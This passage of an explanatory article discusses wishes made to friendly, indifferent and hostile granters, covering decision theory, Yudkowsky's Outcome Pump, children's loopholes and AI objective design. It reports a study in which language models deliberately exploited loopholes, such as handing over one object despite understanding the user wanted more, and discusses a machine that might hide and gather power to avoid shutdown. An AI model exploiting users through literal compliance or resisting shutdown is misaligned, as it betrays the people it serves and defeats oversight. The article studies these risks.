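A wish to undo an earlier wish has a related difficulty, because restoring the default also erases what the wisher has learned since. In a tale told in the computer game *Planescape: Torment* (1999), an old woman offers a man with no memory his third wish. She explains that his second was to put everything back as it was before the first. He asks to know who he is, and she tells him that this was his first wish too. Undoing that wish had also erased his evidence that it was a mistake.

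The other objection to the empty wish concerns responsibility. Critics in the same discussion observed that if a granter changes nothing, the wisher and everyone they love will still die over the next seventy years or so, and humanity will eventually become extinct. A chooser who could have prevented this is still responsible for it, even if they call the choice "no effect". One critic argued that if humanity has a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a couple of centuries, declining to change anything means accepting that risk.

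An expected-utility calculation also needs a realistic value for the default. If only survival mattered, with survival worth 1 and extinction 0, the default would be worth 0.1, and a wish to save humanity would be better than refusing whenever the chance of a friendly granter was above 0.1. But the objection doesn't show that the wisher should ask. A defender of the empty wish replied that it leaves up to seventy years to solve the problem another way, whereas a hostile granter might kill everyone at once. The value of the default should include those years, which raises the threshold above 0.1.

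### Granters who predict the choice

An agent that can grant wishes may also be able to foresee them. It could then harm the people it expects to make a wish, before anyone speaks, instead of those who actually make one. Suppose a granter predicted yesterday whether the wisher would make a wish today, and did 900 units of hidden harm if it expected one. Today it will honestly grant a wish worth 100 units, whatever it predicted.

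This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* describes two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the chooser to take both. Under causal decision theory, people should judge an option by what it would bring about. Their choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so they should take both. Under evidential decision theory, people should judge an option by what they should expect given that they choose it. They should expect $1,000,000 if they take only the opaque box and $1,000 if they take both, so they should take only the opaque box.

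On the causal view, the wisher should ask the predicting granter for the 100, because asking cannot change what happened yesterday. On the evidential view, the choice depends on how accurate the predictions are. If they are correct with probability q whichever way the wisher chooses, asking is worth 100 − 900q and refusing is worth −900(1 − q), so refusing is better when q is above 5/9. (The limit on r is also 5/9, but this is a coincidence of the figures.) Whether to refuse such a granter therefore depends on the wisher's decision theory as well as their beliefs about the granter.

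Prediction also complicates the top right cell of the table, where the granter harms people who refuse. In *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a near-perfect predictor called Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it does so only because it expects the victim to pay. Once threatened, the victim finds that paying looks better than exposure. But Omega would not have threatened someone who had bound themselves beforehand never to pay. Similarly, a granter that punishes refusals might approach only people it expects to give in, so a wisher it knows to be stubborn would never meet it.

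An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses among policies, which are rules for what to do after each thing it might observe. It calculates each policy's expected utility using the beliefs it held before observing anything. It then follows the best policy, even if a different act looks better after the observation. Such an agent refuses to pay Omega. It also refuses the wish from the granter who harms people predicted to ask, if the predictions are accurate enough, because a policy of asking leads to the harm.

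#### The Evil Genie Puzzle

In the Evil Genie Puzzle, as *decision theory with f ed up reference classes* recounts it, a genie offers someone a choice between a million dollars (a perfect life in an earlier version) and a pelting with rotten eggs. If the genie predicts that the person will choose the million, it creates clones who find themselves in what seems to be the same situation and make the same choice. Someone facing the choice therefore can't be sure whether they are the original or a clone. The original gets the money, and the genie tortures the clones. Choosing the eggs is the equivalent of refusing a wish, except that it does the chooser some minor harm.

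Either choice brings regret as soon as the person has made it. Someone who has asked for the million can infer that the clones exist and that they are almost certainly a clone. They should expect torture and wish they had taken the eggs. Someone who has taken the eggs can infer that the genie made no clones, so they must be the original and would have received a million dollars if they had asked for it.

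Suppose the million is worth 100, torture −900 and the eggs −1, and there are only nine clones. A person who asks for the million has a one in ten chance of being the original, so the choice is worth 10 − 810 = −800 to them, compared with −1 for the eggs. An updateless agent that gives the clones' welfare the same weight as its own also takes the eggs, but it decides by comparing policies. Asking for the million leads to a world with one rich person and nine victims, while taking the eggs leads to a world with one person covered in egg. The agent doesn't treat its regret afterwards as a reason to have followed the worse policy.

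The same reasoning applies in a simpler case without clones or predictions. Ten selfish people are asleep. An experimenter wakes one at random and offers two buttons. The first gives a mild shock and sends everyone home. The second gives a candy bar, after which the experimenter wakes the other nine and offers them the same buttons, except that for them the first does nothing and the second gives the shock. Nobody can tell whether they woke first. If all ten would choose alike, and the shock is as unpleasant as the candy is pleasant, a policy of pressing the first button leaves each sleeper worse off by an average of 0.1 shocks. Pressing the second leaves each worse off by an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Before the experimenter wakes anyone, pressing the first button is therefore the better policy for each of them, even though the person who presses it will then learn that they could have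 had the candy.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that all ten people choose alike. If the others would press the first button regardless, a selfish person would do better by pressing the second, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The answer to the Evil Genie Puzzle also depends on how much the chooser cares about the clones. Armstrong (2011) showed that selfish and altruistic agents should decide differently in related problems where people are unsure which of several observers they are. With nine clones and the values above, an updateless agent judging the policy from the original's position would ask for the million if it cared about each clone less than about one eightieth as much as it cared about itself. Such little concern is easier to understand if the clones aren't copies in any deep sense. They could be strangers with different memories and tastes who happen to make this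 one decision in the same way. Updateless decision theory doesn't specify how much the agent should care about them.

Averaging over everyone the chooser might be doesn't settle the matter either. *decision theory with f ed up reference classes* compares three ways of averaging, all of which recommend the eggs, and finds a fault in each. The first averages only over the people who would face the offer if the chooser took a given option. In a milder puzzle, a genie offers $1,000,001 or $10, and if it predicts the larger sum it creates 999,999 clones who each receive $1. The average under the larger wish is $2, so this rule recommends the $10, even though nobody would lose anything by the larger wish. The second rule compares options two at a time and can rank B above A, C above B and A above C. The third includes everyone who would face the offer under any option. In the post's example, adding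 a disastrous button that nobody would press brings an extra person into the average and reverses the choice between the two sensible options.

The post leans towards the view that no option is best when the choice determines who might be making it. Its critics reply that an agent who could rewrite its own decision rule would adopt the updateless rule in advance, and that this is a reason to follow that rule now. Their reply is persuasive for someone who already knows, before any genie appears, whose welfare they will care about. Someone who hasn't settled that before meeting the genie still has to decide whether the clones' suffering counts against the wish.

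## Indifferent, self-interested and hostile granters

In the argument for refusing, the bad outcome comes from a hostile granter. But a wish can also go wrong when the granter has no ill will and is only indifferent or self-interested. A wisher who fears such a granter might do better to word the request more carefully than to refuse, so the best choice depends on the source of the danger as well as its size.

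### The Outcome Pump

A granter can be indifferent because it has no mind. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined the Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. For example, if the user connects its sensors to a coin and specifies heads, the coin will land heads when tossed. It works within the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too improbable, the device breaks down before it happens.

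The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset, through a setting called the future function. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, the odds on a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, if an outcome x ordinarily has probability P(x), and the device resets time with probability R(x) whenever x occurs, the new probability of x is proportional to

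P(x) × (1 − R(x)).

This lets a user ask for as much of something as possible without knowing how much is attainable. In Yudkowsky's example, a mysterious machine dispenses money. The user sets the chance of a reset at 99.999999 per cent for $10 and 99.99999 per cent for $100. A reset is almost certain either way, but $100 is ten times as likely as $10 to escape one.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building. Their elderly mother is trapped inside, and nobody is near enough to hear a call for help. The device can't process English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software select the rest of her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the middle of the building. The user looks around for a fire engine or a strong passer-by. Then the gas main explodes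 and throws the mother's shattered body high into the air.

The formula shows how this can happen without malice. Suppose that a firefighter would ordinarily have carried the mother 30 metres from the middle of the building with probability 0.1, and that an explosion would have thrown her 300 metres with probability 0.0001. If the chance of escaping a reset is one in a billion at 30 metres and one in 100,000 at 300 metres, the two outcomes have weights of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, making the explosion ten times as likely as the rescue. If the device were set so that 300 metres was only ten times as likely as 30 metres to escape a reset, the rescue would still be a hundred times as likely as the explosion. The mother dies because the device favours distance very strongly and has no instruction about whether she should be alive.

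The device has a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, so the device is very unlikely to produce a future in which that happens, and the user can't remember ever having pressed it. After the explosion, the user starts to reach for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes them. The button was supposed to rule out futures that the user would hate, but it rules out only those in which the user presses it, so the device can still produce a future in which the user dies before reaching it.

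A more careful user might have forbidden explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's retelling, the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid that too, but each new clause rules out only one bad outcome. Yudkowsky concludes that no short wish made to such a device is safe.

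The user doesn't foresee these outcomes because a human helper would never consider them. A person asked to get the mother out of the building might help or pretend not to hear, but wouldn't think of blowing it up. Yudkowsky compares this oversight to that of some biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals limit their breeding. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. This is stronger evidence than the story because selection is a real process, and it met the experimenters' criterion in an unexpected way without any ill will.

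In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and his institute, MIRI, had once thought human values would be very hard for superintelligent machines to understand or predict. He called that claim false and said the essay doesn't argue for it. The essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest full description, and its example is not an artificial intelligence. He thinks this complexity matters for artificial intelligence because it affects how much a designer has to get into a system's goals, which is a separate question from whether the system could work out what people value.

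### Granters with aims of their own

A self-interested granter has to comply with the words of a wish but would rather do something else. Children are often in this position. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) describes a girl whose mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The girl wants to keep playing but worries about disobeying, so she heaps her toys on the bed. This is a *loophole*, an outcome that fits the words of a request but defeats its purpose.

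Her choice makes sense if the loophole upsets her mother less than an open refusal would. Suppose she values keeping the toys out at +5, her mother's anger at a refusal at −8, and her mother's irritation at the loophole at −4. Then refusing is worth −3 to her, putting the toys away is worth 0, and using the loophole is worth +1. She needs the loophole only because her aims differ from her mother's and an open refusal would make her mother angry.

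In *Loopholes* (2025), participants predicted that others would be most likely to exploit a loophole when the two sides' goals conflicted and not complying would have negative consequences. Loopholes were most common between equals and among subordinates. The paper opens with an example from the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block several thousand marching mill-workers. The Cossacks wanted to let the workers through and found a way to do so within their orders. They formed a line, then kept their horses perfectly still while the marchers ducked underneath.

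#### How children learn to use loopholes

Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. They reported that 45 per cent of the children were currently using loopholes and another 15 per cent had done so in the past. Among those who had stopped, the behaviour began at an average age of 5.6, peaked at 7.4 and ended at 9.3. One child who was told to do some reading read one sentence. Another was told to stop jumping on "that couch" and moved to a different one. Parents can mistake confusion for cunning, and the researchers doubted reports of two-year-olds using loopholes.

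The same researchers asked 55 adults to rate stories in which a child obeyed a parent, openly disobeyed or found a loophole. The adults expected a loophole to get the child into less trouble than disobedience, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They also expected the parent to be less upset and more amused. In a pilot study with 20 children, those aged six to ten saw a larger difference in trouble than the younger ones, though the evidence for this change with age was weak. A nine-year-old pointed out that a boy in one story could pretend to be confused and get to play more video games.

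*Learning Loopholes* (2025) reports on four studies with 733 participants in all. Children aged 5 to 10 predicted that other children would use loopholes more when goals conflicted, and they became better at inventing loopholes as they got older. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as disobedience, while children of five to eight expected it to bring less. By eight, children could reliably think of a loophole on demand. (The number of children in that last study is unclear, since the magazine gives 140 and the website BOLD gives fifty.)

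This timing suggests that using a loophole takes some understanding of what the other person meant. Bridgers and colleagues sketched a model of this reasoning. The listener first works out the speaker's likely goal and predicts what complying would lead to. If the result would be bad for the listener, they search for other things the words could mean, giving more weight to the useful ones, and then act as though one of those were the intended meaning. The Outcome Pump takes none of these steps, and because it never identifies the user's goal, it can't depart from that goal on purpose.

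Using a loophole does not always get someone into less trouble than refusing. A child told to stop hitting his sister who starts kicking her instead may get into more trouble than if he had kept hitting. In an experiment with 360 people, *Skirting the Sacred* found that loopholes had milder consequences than refusal for the person using them in neutral situations, but equally bad consequences when the person used them to dodge a moral obligation. If the girl with the toys expected her mother to be as angry about the loophole as about a refusal, both would be worth −3 to her, and she would tidy up.

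A wisher usually has less influence over a genie than a parent has over a child. The genie can't refuse a wish, but it may face no consequences for using a loophole, because the wisher can't punish it. Its duty to comply may even make things worse for the wisher. An unwilling granter would leave the wisher with the default if it could refuse. Since it can't, it has to find an outcome that fits the words of the wish and suits its own aims.

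A self-interested granter harms the wisher only as far as its aims require. The girl's mother finds the toys on the bed instead of the floor, which is hardly worse than if she had said nothing. A wisher who expects this sort of outcome has little to lose, so the threshold probability for making the wish is low. The loss is large only if the granter wants something the wisher can't do without.

### Language models with a conflicting aim

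In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues wrote that the machines of the time did not misunderstand people on purpose. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, would use loopholes if they had a reason to. They gave each model a goal that conflicted with a user's request.

In the first setting, the model controlled a stock of objects, such as gold rings or pencils. Its instructions were to keep as many as possible but to hand objects over when a user requested them. The user asked for "some". One ring can count as some, but a person who asks for some rings almost certainly wants more than one. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or about 66 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one object even when it had 10,000. Most other models gave more than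 one, and usually gave more when they had more.

The price of the objects had no clear effect on any model, though Choi and colleagues would expect a person to be more willing to comply when an object costs one cent than when it costs a hundred dollars. They also asked the models separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. All the larger models answered correctly every time, so those that handed over a single object were not misreading the request.

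The rules in the second setting could be read two ways because they combined "and" with "or". In one card game, a player earned 10 points if the card was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had a letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The model's card was heart-shaped and black, with an H, so it earned 10 points if the H was enough by itself and 90 if the card also had to be a diamond. The model had to get as many points as it could. In one recorded answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out both readings and claimed 90 points.

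A single answer like this could come from a habit of reading such sentences one way. The researchers therefore paired each example with another that swapped the two scores. On their scale from 0 to 100, a model that always used the same reading would average 50. A model that always chose the more profitable reading would score 100 in the game and 0 in a matching set of tax problems, where it had to decide how much a client owed.

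| Model | Asked for "some" | Card game (loophole: above 50) | Tax (loophole: below 50) | Correct in the game when the rule was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | More than one | 69.8 | 39.2 | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One | 59.7 | 43.4 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | More than one | 55.3 | 43.9 | 99.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | More than one | 54.0 | 31.2 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Usually one | 51.4 | 42.1 | 94.2% |

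Claude had the highest score in the card game but fell far short of 100, and Llama's score was not significantly different from 50. So the models that took advantage of "some" were not always the ones that took advantage of the ambiguous rules. The tax scores are harder to interpret because several models, including Claude and GPT-4o, said more often than not, when asked what the government would prefer, that it would want the client to pay the lower rate. Some of them reasoned that high taxes can reduce revenue. A model that believes this may see no conflict between saving the client money and doing what the government wants.

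For the third setting, Choi and colleagues took 36 stories from the research on people and asked each model to choose between complying, refusing and using a loophole. In one story, someone asks a worker to put some paper in the printer, and the loophole is to add one sheet. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash again tended to choose loopholes more often. Among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the share of loopholes rose from 21.7 per cent in the smallest to 32.4 per cent in the second largest in the series, but the largest model did not continue this rise. Whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate had no consistent effect on the models' choices, although it does affect people's.

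These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The experiment also gave the models their conflicting aims, so it doesn't measure how often a system would have such aims without being given them. But it shows that a granter can identify what a person wants, comply with the words and still give the person something else. Clear wording mostly worked on granters that would have profited from a loophole. When the rule allowed only one result, these models accepted the less profitable one at least 93 per cent of the time, as the last column of the table shows.

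### What a hostile granter needs to know

A hostile granter has to know what its victim dislikes, because the outcome that is worst for one wisher may be harmless to another. An indifferent granter doesn't need this knowledge. Like a self-interested granter, it picks the outcome that best serves its own aim, and any harm to the wisher is a side effect.

Friendly and hostile granters need the same knowledge about a person, and the more they have, the more they can help or harm. This gives a wisher a reason to be careful with explicit constraints, the clauses that rule out particular outcomes. If a father asks for money "without any harm to my son", a hostile granter that knew nothing about him learns that he has a son and cares what happens to him. It can then look for a loophole in the clause that would let it harm the son. The same clause would give an indifferent granter no motive to target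 him.

One might hope that a hostile granter would be too ignorant of human life to do its worst. Return to the wisher who thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the granter is friendly, and who stands to gain 100 or lose 900. Suppose that a hostile granter tries to pick the ruinous outcome but succeeds only with probability k, and otherwise provides the fortune by mistake. The wish is then worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × [100 − 1,000k] = 100 − 200k.

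This is above zero only if k is below 0.5. Even a granter that chose between the two outcomes by tossing a coin would cancel the wisher's expected gain. A hostile granter's ignorance therefore gives the wisher little protection when the bad outcome would do so much more harm than the good one would do good.

A hostile granter in a wish story also keeps to the words of the wish, which is odd behaviour for an enemy. In an online discussion of genies, one reader objected that this was a very human kind of malice. People who sell fake cures, for example, like to be able to say that they made an honest mistake, but a superhuman machine would hardly need an excuse. Another reader replied that the granter need not be pretending. An agent with a harmful aim and a rule binding it to the literal words could understand a request perfectly and still do the worst thing the words allowed. The reply shows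 that such a granter is possible, but also that careful wording can protect a wisher from an enemy only if the enemy is bound by such a rule.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) supplied the slogan for the view that a granter can understand what the wisher meant and still do something else. The title suggests a machine that hears an instruction, knows what the speaker wants and disobeys. A defender of the essay says it instead warns that people will give a machine a goal that fails to capture what they intended, and that the machine will pursue that goal exactly.

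One objection is that a granter which cares enough about a request to work out its literal meaning will also care about its obvious implications. When someone asks where an object is and hears "look behind you", they understand that the object is probably behind them, not just that they have been told to look. Even the literal meaning of a sentence depends on context, and there is no obvious line between the context needed to understand the words and the context needed to understand the intention. Someone would have to make a special effort to build a machine that used the first and ignored the second.

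The reply is that a genie can work out a wisher's intention without wanting to fulfil it. One participant in the discussion imagined a "squish djinn" that somehow takes a request as an order to squash the speaker. It knows that the speaker doesn't want to be squashed, but it sees no connection between what people want and what they request, so it squashes them anyway. The same participant conceded that nobody was proposing to build a machine that interpreted speech this way, and thought the example was an argument only against trying to write a fixed command into a machine.

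This concession settles part of the dispute. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, is a real literal granter. It has no model of what the programmer wants, which is one reason programmers have to spell everything out. The Outcome Pump is similar because it receives a formula about distance and has nothing to interpret. A granter that takes wishes in ordinary speech has to interpret much more before it can act, and it would be surprising if it understood every word and missed the point. With such a granter, a wisher has more reason to worry about how it will use what it understands, and less about being misunderstood.

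Present language models have strengthened the objection. A recent critic of Bensinger's essay argued that it assumes programmers write the machine's goal by hand, which they don't do for language models. On this view, the essay shows at most that a machine *might* not care what people meant, which isn't enough to predict disaster with confidence. The critic also complained that defenders switch between the modest claim that a machine could take people too literally and the much stronger claim that it probably will.

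One answer, from Yudkowsky's 2024 note, is that a machine's ability to predict what people value doesn't settle what the machine itself will want. The experiment by Choi and colleagues supports this. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly identified that the user wanted more than one object but still gave only one.

A defender of language models could fairly respond that Gemini did follow the intention of whoever wrote its instructions, which was to keep as many objects as possible. It served that person at the user's expense, so the experiment doesn't show a machine that understands people but is indifferent to all of them. The result for the user was the same, though, and a granter that understands its wisher very well may still be working for someone else.

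The critic is right that a granter who understands the wish and doesn't care could be possible without being likely. But when the threshold probability is 0.9, refusing is the better choice if the chance of a bad outcome exceeds one in ten. The wisher can therefore ignore the possibility of such a granter only if it is improbable, not merely unproven.

Two participants in the earlier discussion also disagreed about how much safer a granter would be if it respected the obvious implications of a request. One thought it would be many orders of magnitude safer than a literal one, but still expected it to respect human wishes about as much as humans respect those of alligators. The other thought it might be ten times safer and would use it only if desperate. He added, however, that if he had to choose between such a granter and leaving the world exactly as it was, he would probably accept the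 granter, because he expected the future to go badly anyway.

### When better wording is enough

Suppose a wish for a fortune permits 100 outcomes. Eighty are worth 100 to the wisher, and the other twenty are ruinous and worth −900. If an indifferent granter is equally likely to pick any of them, the wish is worth 80 − 180 = −100. If the wisher adds a clause that rules out fifteen of the ruinous outcomes, eighty good outcomes and five bad ones remain. The wish is then worth about +41, so the wisher should make it. A hostile granter would still pick one of the five ruinous outcomes, so with that granter the wish is worth −900 with or without the clause.

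The example makes careful wording look more effective than it is, because an indifferent granter needn't choose at random. The Outcome Pump strongly favoured distance, and several of the quickest ways to move the mother were fatal. After the user forbade explosions, the device used the next fatal method. An indifferent granter that pursues its target this hard can be almost as difficult to restrain as an enemy. A weaker one is much safer. Someone who asks it to move a chair away from the wall has little reason to fear a gas explosion. Yudkowsky put genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent in a separate class from those for which no wish is safe.

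With a self-interested granter, the wisher needs to know what the granter wants. If the granter wants to keep its gold rings, asking for "ten rings" instead of "some rings" removes a loophole it would be tempted to use. The wisher could also ask for something the granter doesn't mind giving up. Closing loopholes that don't benefit the granter is wasted effort, unless the wisher has misjudged what it wants.

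A wisher who can't tell which kind of granter they have met must combine these cases. If they put the chances at 0.5 for a friendly granter, 0.4 for an indifferent one that picks at random and 0.1 for a hostile one, the original wish is worth 50 − 40 − 90 = −80. Adding the clause raises this to about 50 + 16 − 90 = −24. Even wording that made the indifferent granter always provide the fortune would only raise it to 50 + 40 − 90 = 0, the same as refusing. At these stakes, if the chance of a hostile granter is any higher than 0.1, the wisher should refuse, unless the wording can rule out every ruinous outcome and the granter is bound to obey it.

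## Whether explicit constraints can make a wish safe

A wisher who fears a hostile granter can compare the worst outcome a wish permits with the default, which is the outcome of refusing. If the worst outcome is no worse than the default, the wish is *safe*, because any granter that follows its wording will leave the wisher at least as well off as refusing would.

Write S(w) for the set of outcomes that the wish w permits. The wish is safe when

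min u(o) ≥ u(d), taken over every outcome o in S(w).

Someone with a safe wish doesn't need to estimate how likely the granter is to be friendly, because even a hostile granter could not leave them worse off than the default.

An explicit constraint narrows S(w) to a subset, whose worst outcome can't be worse than the worst in S(w). Adding a clause therefore never makes the worst case worse, though it may not improve it. This assumes that the granter has to obey the clause and already knows everything the wisher values. At least one outcome must also satisfy all the clauses, because otherwise we can't tell from the wish what the granter will do.

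### A wish with a thousand outcomes

Suppose the default is worth 0 and a wish permits 1,000 outcomes. Of these, 936 are worth 100 each and the other 64 are ruinous, worth −900 each. The wisher adds five clauses, each of which removes half of the remaining ruinous outcomes and none of the good ones.

| Clauses added | Ruinous outcomes left | Chance that a random pick is ruinous | Value if the granter picks at random | Value if the granter is hostile |
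|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 6.4% | +36 | −900 |
| 1 | 32 | 3.3% | +67 | −900 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.7% | +83 | −900 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8% | +92 | −900 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4% | +96 | −900 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2% | +98 | −900 |

With five clauses in the wish, a granter that picks an outcome at random does harm only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but a hostile one still picks one of the two ruinous outcomes that remain.

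A wisher who fears hostility should therefore choose clauses by how bad the outcomes they remove are, rather than how many they remove. Suppose that two of the 64 bad outcomes are ruinous and the other 62 are nuisances worth −50. A clause against the nuisances raises the value of a random pick from about 89 to 98, while a clause against the ruinous outcomes raises it only to 91. If the granter is hostile, the first clause changes nothing, while the second improves the result from −900 to −50.

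If the worst outcome is −50, the wish still isn't safe, but it may be worth making. When a friendly granter would provide an outcome worth 100, the threshold probability falls from 0.9 to 1/3. A wisher who thinks the chance of a friendly granter is 0.8 needs to rule out only outcomes worse than −400. Constraints can therefore be worth adding even if they don't make the wish safe, as long as they deal with the worst outcomes, which the wisher has to think of first.

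### An entire morality

The Open-Source Wish Project gave its wishes version numbers. Yudkowsky quotes its Wish For Immortality 1.1 at the start of his essay on the Outcome Pump. The wisher asks for a healthy, uninjured and apparently normal version of their present body that heals much faster than average. They also ask for protection from any illness that causes pain or disability for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. The passage he quotes still permits ten days of agony every year, and it doesn't mention the wisher's family and friends.

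Yudkowsky thinks the project is futile, except as a lesson in how not to approach the problem. He imagines the wish it would have written for the user whose mother is trapped in the burning building. The wish defines "mother", then forbids exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to carry out the body. The user arrives at each clause by foreseeing a consequence they dislike, such as the mother's death, and forbidding the event that would cause it. Since countless events could cause the same consequence, the wish grows into a list of judgements on every possible course of events.

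The user could try to forbid the consequences directly by asking for the mother to be alive. But they also care about her health and state of mind, and would prefer a firefighter to a rescue that traumatised her. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky also asks about sacrificing the life of a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. The user can't tell in advance which of these judgements the granter will need, because that depends on how it grants the wish. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality". He says a finite message could describe that morality, but it would be very long.

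The argument is about how much a granter has to take into account, so a short wish can be enough if the granter supplies the considerations it leaves out. Yudkowsky's example is "I wish for you to do what I should wish for," which is safe with a granter that shares all the wisher's standards of judgement. He adds that such a granter doesn't need to hear a wish at all.

The same request is harder to assess when the granter is hostile. If the wording binds the granter, the request seems to permit only what the wisher has most reason to want, and so to pass the worst-case test. But someone has to decide what "should" means, and a hostile granter could pick a moral code under which the wisher ought to wish for punishment. The request is safe only if whatever enforces the wording also applies the wisher's own standards, and anything able to do that would be close to a friendly granter.

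Other short wishes have similar problems. According to the 2011 blog post *Constraints for wish construction*, the novelist Charles Stross proposed wishing that the outcome of his wishes would be positive for everyone affected, with each person defining "positive" for themselves. A hostile granter could comply by changing what people regard as positive. A reader of the post recalled a story in which a woman wishes for the demon who grants wishes to fall in love with her, unselfishly and permanently, and then lets him take care of everything else. Her wish would make a hostile demon friendly, but he would still be hostile when he granted it, and he would choose what form his love took.

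### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved something like Yudkowsky's claim for an AI system that pursues a fixed objective. In their model, a designer places a value on every outcome but can give the system only an approximate version of those values. The system knows how the world works and does whatever scores highest on the approximation. They measure how much the approximation reveals about the designer's real values in bits, and this number sets a minimum length for the designer's message. If the system is to reach an average value of at least V, then

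bits ≥ (1/a) × D(V, v).

Here a is the highest chance a capable system would have of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. The number v is slightly above the value of pursuing an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. It grows without limit as v approaches zero.

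For example, let V be 0.5 and v be 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If no particular outcome has more than a one in a billion chance of being attainable, the designer has to send at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A wish of a hundred letters, at eight bits a letter, contains only 800 bits. Dividing by a increases the requirement so much because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be attainable. The message therefore has to cover a long list of alternatives.

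The theorem assumes that the designer's values don't depend on which outcomes are attainable, and that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent. Under the second assumption, the system could learn how bad it is for the mother to die in an explosion without learning anything about how bad it is for her to die in a fall. Human values aren't independent in this way, so Marklund and colleagues extended the result to groups of outcomes, with equal values within a group and independent values between groups. The bound keeps its form, but *a* becomes the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that *a* could still be tiny because, in a world without chance events, similar outcomes might be either all attainable or all unattainable. But if the groups were as broad as "she lives" and "she dies", a capable system could reach almost any of them, so *a* would be close to 1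 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The result is therefore stronger the more finely people's values distinguish between outcomes, and Yudkowsky's questions about the dog and the fugue are meant to show that these distinctions are very fine.

In the same model, a short wish can still help if the granter is weak enough. Marklund and colleagues compare the system's performance with that of the best policy chosen without knowing the world or the designer's values. They treat that policy as useless but harmless, much like a default. They proved that however few bits the designer can send, there is some objective, and some limit on how hard the system pursues it, that will beat this baseline. The proof requires only that the policies tied for best under that ignorance sometimes differ in their actual results. It shows that a suitable limit exists, but a wisher would still have to find it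 and would need a granter that accepted it.

### Bounded wishes

In arguments about wishes, one person often keeps adding clauses while another keeps finding ways round them, until the first gives up. One critic points out that this doesn't prove that adding clauses is futile, because each new way round may be harder for the granter to carry out than the last. If the chance of disaster falls from 99 per cent to 90 and then to 80 with each added clause, the wisher is making progress and should continue. The effort is hopeless only if the chance stays high however many clauses the wisher adds. In the illustration with 1,000 outcomes, the last two ruinous ones would do no harm if the granter could not bring them about.

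The critic recommends *bounded* wishes, which ask for a fixed amount and don't reward the granter for exceeding it. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible might gain by seizing the world's metal, but a machine that has a paperclip factory and must make exactly one paperclip has no reason to. A time limit also helps, because a scheme that takes twenty years is useless to a granter with only one. The critic adds a penalty for causing deaths and combines all of these in a single request for the machine to make at most a million paperclips for under $10,000 within a year, without causing anyone's death, directly or indirectly, or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years.

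The limits compensate for one another's weaknesses. A machine with only a fixed number to reach might hide and gather power to avoid being switched off before it finished, but the deadline leaves it little time to do so. If it had only a deadline, it might build something that kept consuming the planet after the year ended, which the penalty for deaths is meant to discourage.

Opponents reply that the clauses all miss the schemes their writers failed to imagine. If each of five clauses independently stopped half of all harmful schemes, only one scheme in 32 would get through, but if all five stopped the same half, the other half would get through. One opponent compares adding clauses to defending medieval France with more pikemen, archers and walls, none of which would help against an invader using a method that no medieval general had imagined. The critic answers that conquering France in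 one second would be nearly impossible for almost any invader. That is a good reason to prefer a time limit to another prohibition, because a time limit also restricts schemes that nobody has thought of. But tight limits also reduce what the granter can usefully do, and a machine that considers only the next minute would be poorly suited to a ten-year project.

The larger difficulty is that a bounded wish removes the granter's motive for doing harm but still permits much of that harm. Removing the motive is enough with an indifferent granter, which will use the factory because that is easiest. A hostile granter isn't looking for the easiest route, and could make one paperclip, blind everyone on Earth and still satisfy every clause of the wish. Bounded wishes are among the best to make of the Outcome Pump, but they offer little protection from a hostile granter.

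### Rules in words and limits on power

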